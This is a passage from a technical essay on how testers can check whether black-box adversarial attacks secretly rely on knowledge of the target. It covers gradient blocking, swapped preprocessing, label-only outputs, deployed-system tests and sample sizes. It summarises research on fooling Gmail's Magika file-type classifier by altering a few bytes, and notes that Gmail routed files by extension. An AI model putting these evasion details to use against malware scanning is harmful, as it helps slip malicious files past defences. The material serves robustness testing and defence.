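with a random sign for each pixel. A valid brightness is a whole number divided by 255, so the sine is zero and the answer stays the same, apart from negligible rounding. But the slope at that point is ±0.001 × 510π ≈ ±1.6, which would swamp slopes of −0.6 and 0.3 like those in the earlier two-pixel example. An attack that submits real image files is unaffected, while one that calculates gradients follows nonsense.

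Neither version catches an attack that loads its own copy of the target's weights or reads the outputs of the network's internal layers. Both versions also fail to reveal prior knowledge. The ten-line program passes again because it never calculates a gradient.

Blocking gradients can also disable a legitimate attack. Suya and colleagues use "hybrid" for attacks that combine queries to the target with surrogate models. Such an attack needs its surrogate's gradients, so it will fail if the tester switches off gradients for the whole program. The tester should block only the target's gradients, and should also check that the surrogate is not a copy of the target under another name.

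### Changing a component without telling the attack

To show that an attack depends on prior knowledge, which none of the checks so far can do, the tester has to make that knowledge wrong. The tester might change the service's resizing method, its input size or the features it measures, then rerun the attack without changing its code.

If the success rate falls, the attack may have relied on the old component, or the new component may have made the task harder. Two more runs help separate these explanations. In one, the tester gives the attack information about the new component, which makes it an "aware" attack. In the other, the tester removes all preprocessing. In the HopSkipJump tests with bilinear resizing, for example, the aware attack needed a larger change to the image than it did on the network without preprocessing, because resizing made the task harder. The unaware attack needed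 a much larger change because it had no information about the resizing.

This comparison shows what the knowledge is worth, but not whether a published attack secretly had it. To find that out, the tester also needs both versions on the original pipeline. These success rates are invented:

| Preprocessing | Published attack | Aware version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| Original | 88% | 90% |
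| Replacement | 40% | 85% |

The published attack does almost as well as the aware version on the original pipeline but much worse on the replacement, so it seems to contain something that fits the original. If the aware version had also fallen to about 40%, the replacement would just have been harder to attack. If the published attack had done much worse than the aware version on both pipelines, it probably wouldn't have contained any information about the original.

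An attack that rediscovers the changed component through queries should pass, provided that it counts those queries. An attack that relies on hidden knowledge can also pass if the tester changes the wrong component or makes too small a change. The test can raise a false alarm when the attacker only guessed. For example, if she assumed an input size of 224 pixels because many public networks use it, her attack may fail after the change even though she never saw the target's code. Only the audit can show where she got the input size, because the experiment shows just that the attack depends on it.

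The hidden component can also be the training data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 transfer attacks and find that most used surrogates with the same training data and class labels as the target. To remove this advantage, they collected about two million pictures from sources such as Flickr and Google's image search. They trained surrogates on some of these pictures, using far fewer classes than the ImageNet targets' 1,000.

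Attacks built on surrogates with only two classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 11% to 21% on average, depending on the method used to generate the noise. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and labels have led researchers to overestimate how well transfer attacks work. Their test still has a link to the targets, because they collected the new pictures using ImageNet's class names.

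### Unknown byte positions in Magika

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025) gives a detailed example of changing a hidden component. Gmail used the file-type classifier Magika to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't detect it.

Magika passes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file to a neural network. Google had published the network's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones. With those weights, researchers could make Magika misclassify 90% of files by changing five bytes in each. They needed to change 13 bytes when the files had to keep working.

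They then withheld information from the attacker. First, they trained a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random starting weights and the order of its training data. Ten-byte attacks built on that surrogate succeeded 35% of the time. In the next test, the target also read different parts of the file. They moved the start of each segment by up to a few hundred bytes and varied the segment lengths, but kept the total at 1,536 bytes. The attacker didn't know the new positions, and attacks from a single surrogate did much worse.

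This fall should be compared with the retrained surrogate, not with the original attack at 90%, because a target that reads different bytes needs retraining, which changes its weights as well as its preprocessing. The researchers made this comparison and found that transfer was still significantly lower when the byte positions differed. The new target had the same architecture and read the same amount of data, so it was probably not much harder to attack for someone who knew the positions.

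The attacker could make up for the missing information with computing power. The researchers reached the success rate of over 90% by training up to 4,096 surrogates, each with random positions, and looking for changes that worked on all of them. The attacker still knew how Magika selects bytes and roughly how far the segments might have moved, and that knowledge belongs in S.

An adaptive attacker did better by sending probe files with shifted bytes to the target and using its outputs to narrow down the likely positions. She then needed fewer surrogates, but had to use some queries for the probes.

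The paper also reports success rates near 100% for larger changes, but against a different defence, adversarial training, in which the target learns from adversarial examples. That defence failed once the attacker changed more bytes than were changed in the training examples. The result doesn't show that larger changes let an attack succeed when the byte positions are unknown.

Google eventually chose a component that is much harder to guess. Before classification, the new system scrambles the bytes with one round of AES encryption, using a secret key. Even an attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. A tester could also use a secret key, because an attack can't contain a list of every possible key.

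Some of that remaining 20% may not be transfer. The researchers suggest that the classifier makes mistakes when many bytes change, and in another test even random changes could fool it. This check should therefore include a run with random changes of the same size. Otherwise, a tester might mistake ordinary errors for evidence that the attack uses information about the hidden component.

### Reducing the answers to labels

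A tester can check a claim that an attack is decision-based by removing the confidence scores from the target's outputs and repeating the run with the same seed. If the program stops or sends different queries, it was using more than the label.

The ten-line program can't run in this setting, because it needs a confidence score to compare its trial pictures. This is consistent with its threat model, which includes access to the top label's confidence. A useful test for a score-based attack is to give it only the outputs its threat model allows. The tester first runs the attack with the confidences of all classes, then with only the top one. If the attack does worse in the second run, it was relying on undeclared outputs. A third run, with the confidence rounded to two decimal places, can show whether the attack needs more precision than a real service offers.

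Removing confidences from the target's output is easy, and DeepAPI has a setting for it. This checks only what the target returns, so a label-only attack may still contain the target's input size, its feature list or an adversarial example computed from its weights. The check can also raise a false alarm when code records confidences for a graph but never uses them to choose a query. If such a program crashes, the tester can replace the confidences with a constant and see whether the queries stay the same.

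### Testing deployed systems chosen in advance

In a laboratory, researchers usually have the target's code and weights, and may use them by accident. They can't do this with a commercial service whose internals they have never seen. A test on deployed systems therefore checks the whole claim that an attack uses only input-output access, as long as the researchers choose the systems, pictures, settings and query limits beforehand and report every result. If they try ten services and publish only the three that the attack fooled, they have used the targets' answers to choose the services.

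Such a test can reveal parts of the pipeline that a laboratory copy lacks. With Gmail's permission, the Magika researchers sent a malicious PDF between accounts they controlled. They found that Gmail also checks file extensions, which an attack on Magika alone would not have revealed. Gmail appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would have classified it. The altered file could get through only after they removed the extension, and the missing extension might make some victims less likely to open it.

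The same example shows that attackers can already know a lot about a deployed target. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they correctly guessed that Gmail used the published network. They confirmed this by sending sample files, and openly called the attack white-box. In other cases, researchers may know a service well from earlier experiments, or its maker may have built it from the same public network that the researchers used as a surrogate.

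An attack's failure on a deployed system is also hard to interpret. The company may have blocked the account, changed the model partway through the test or used labels that don't match the researchers' own. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares attacks that try to make language models break their rules, notes that commercial services limit requests and may suspend accounts. It sets the same limit on calls to the target for every attack, partly because anyone can count those calls directly.

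A competition can get some of the same benefit by keeping one target hidden. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that scored attacks on known models in the first phase and added a hidden evaluator in the second. The team in fifth place moved up to first, and the teams in third and fourth changed places. The final ranking also depended on a review of the teams' reports, so the hidden evaluator may not explain every change. The best score rose from 56.81 to 76.63, so a tester looking only for a general fall in scores would have missed the changes in ranking.

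### What testers can enforce and what they can only sample

A tester can enforce the limits on access during a run by putting the target on a separate machine with a narrow interface, so the attack can't read the target's weights or exceed the query limit. But no interface can prevent the attack from relying on what its author already knew about the target when writing the attack.

In the 2018 competition, attacks received only labels, and the organisers kept the test pictures secret. But every entrant knew from the rules that the targets classified 64-by-64-pixel pictures into 200 classes, and that their makers were expected to train them on Tiny ImageNet, a public dataset. The attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) came second in the targeted track under these conditions. These assumptions weren't hidden, but the result doesn't show how the attack would do against a system whose picture size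 and training data the attacker had to guess.

To find out whether an attack depends on such facts, a tester has to try it on targets where they are false, but can try only some of those targets. Suppose the tester draws ten at random from a large group and the attack works on all ten. An attack that fails on 26% of the group would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident only that the attack fails on no more than about a quarter of the group. To lower that limit to 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need 59 randomly drawn targets without a failure.

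The result applies only to the group from which the tester drew the targets. If all 59 targets accept pictures 64 pixels wide, the tests will not reveal that an attack depends on that width.
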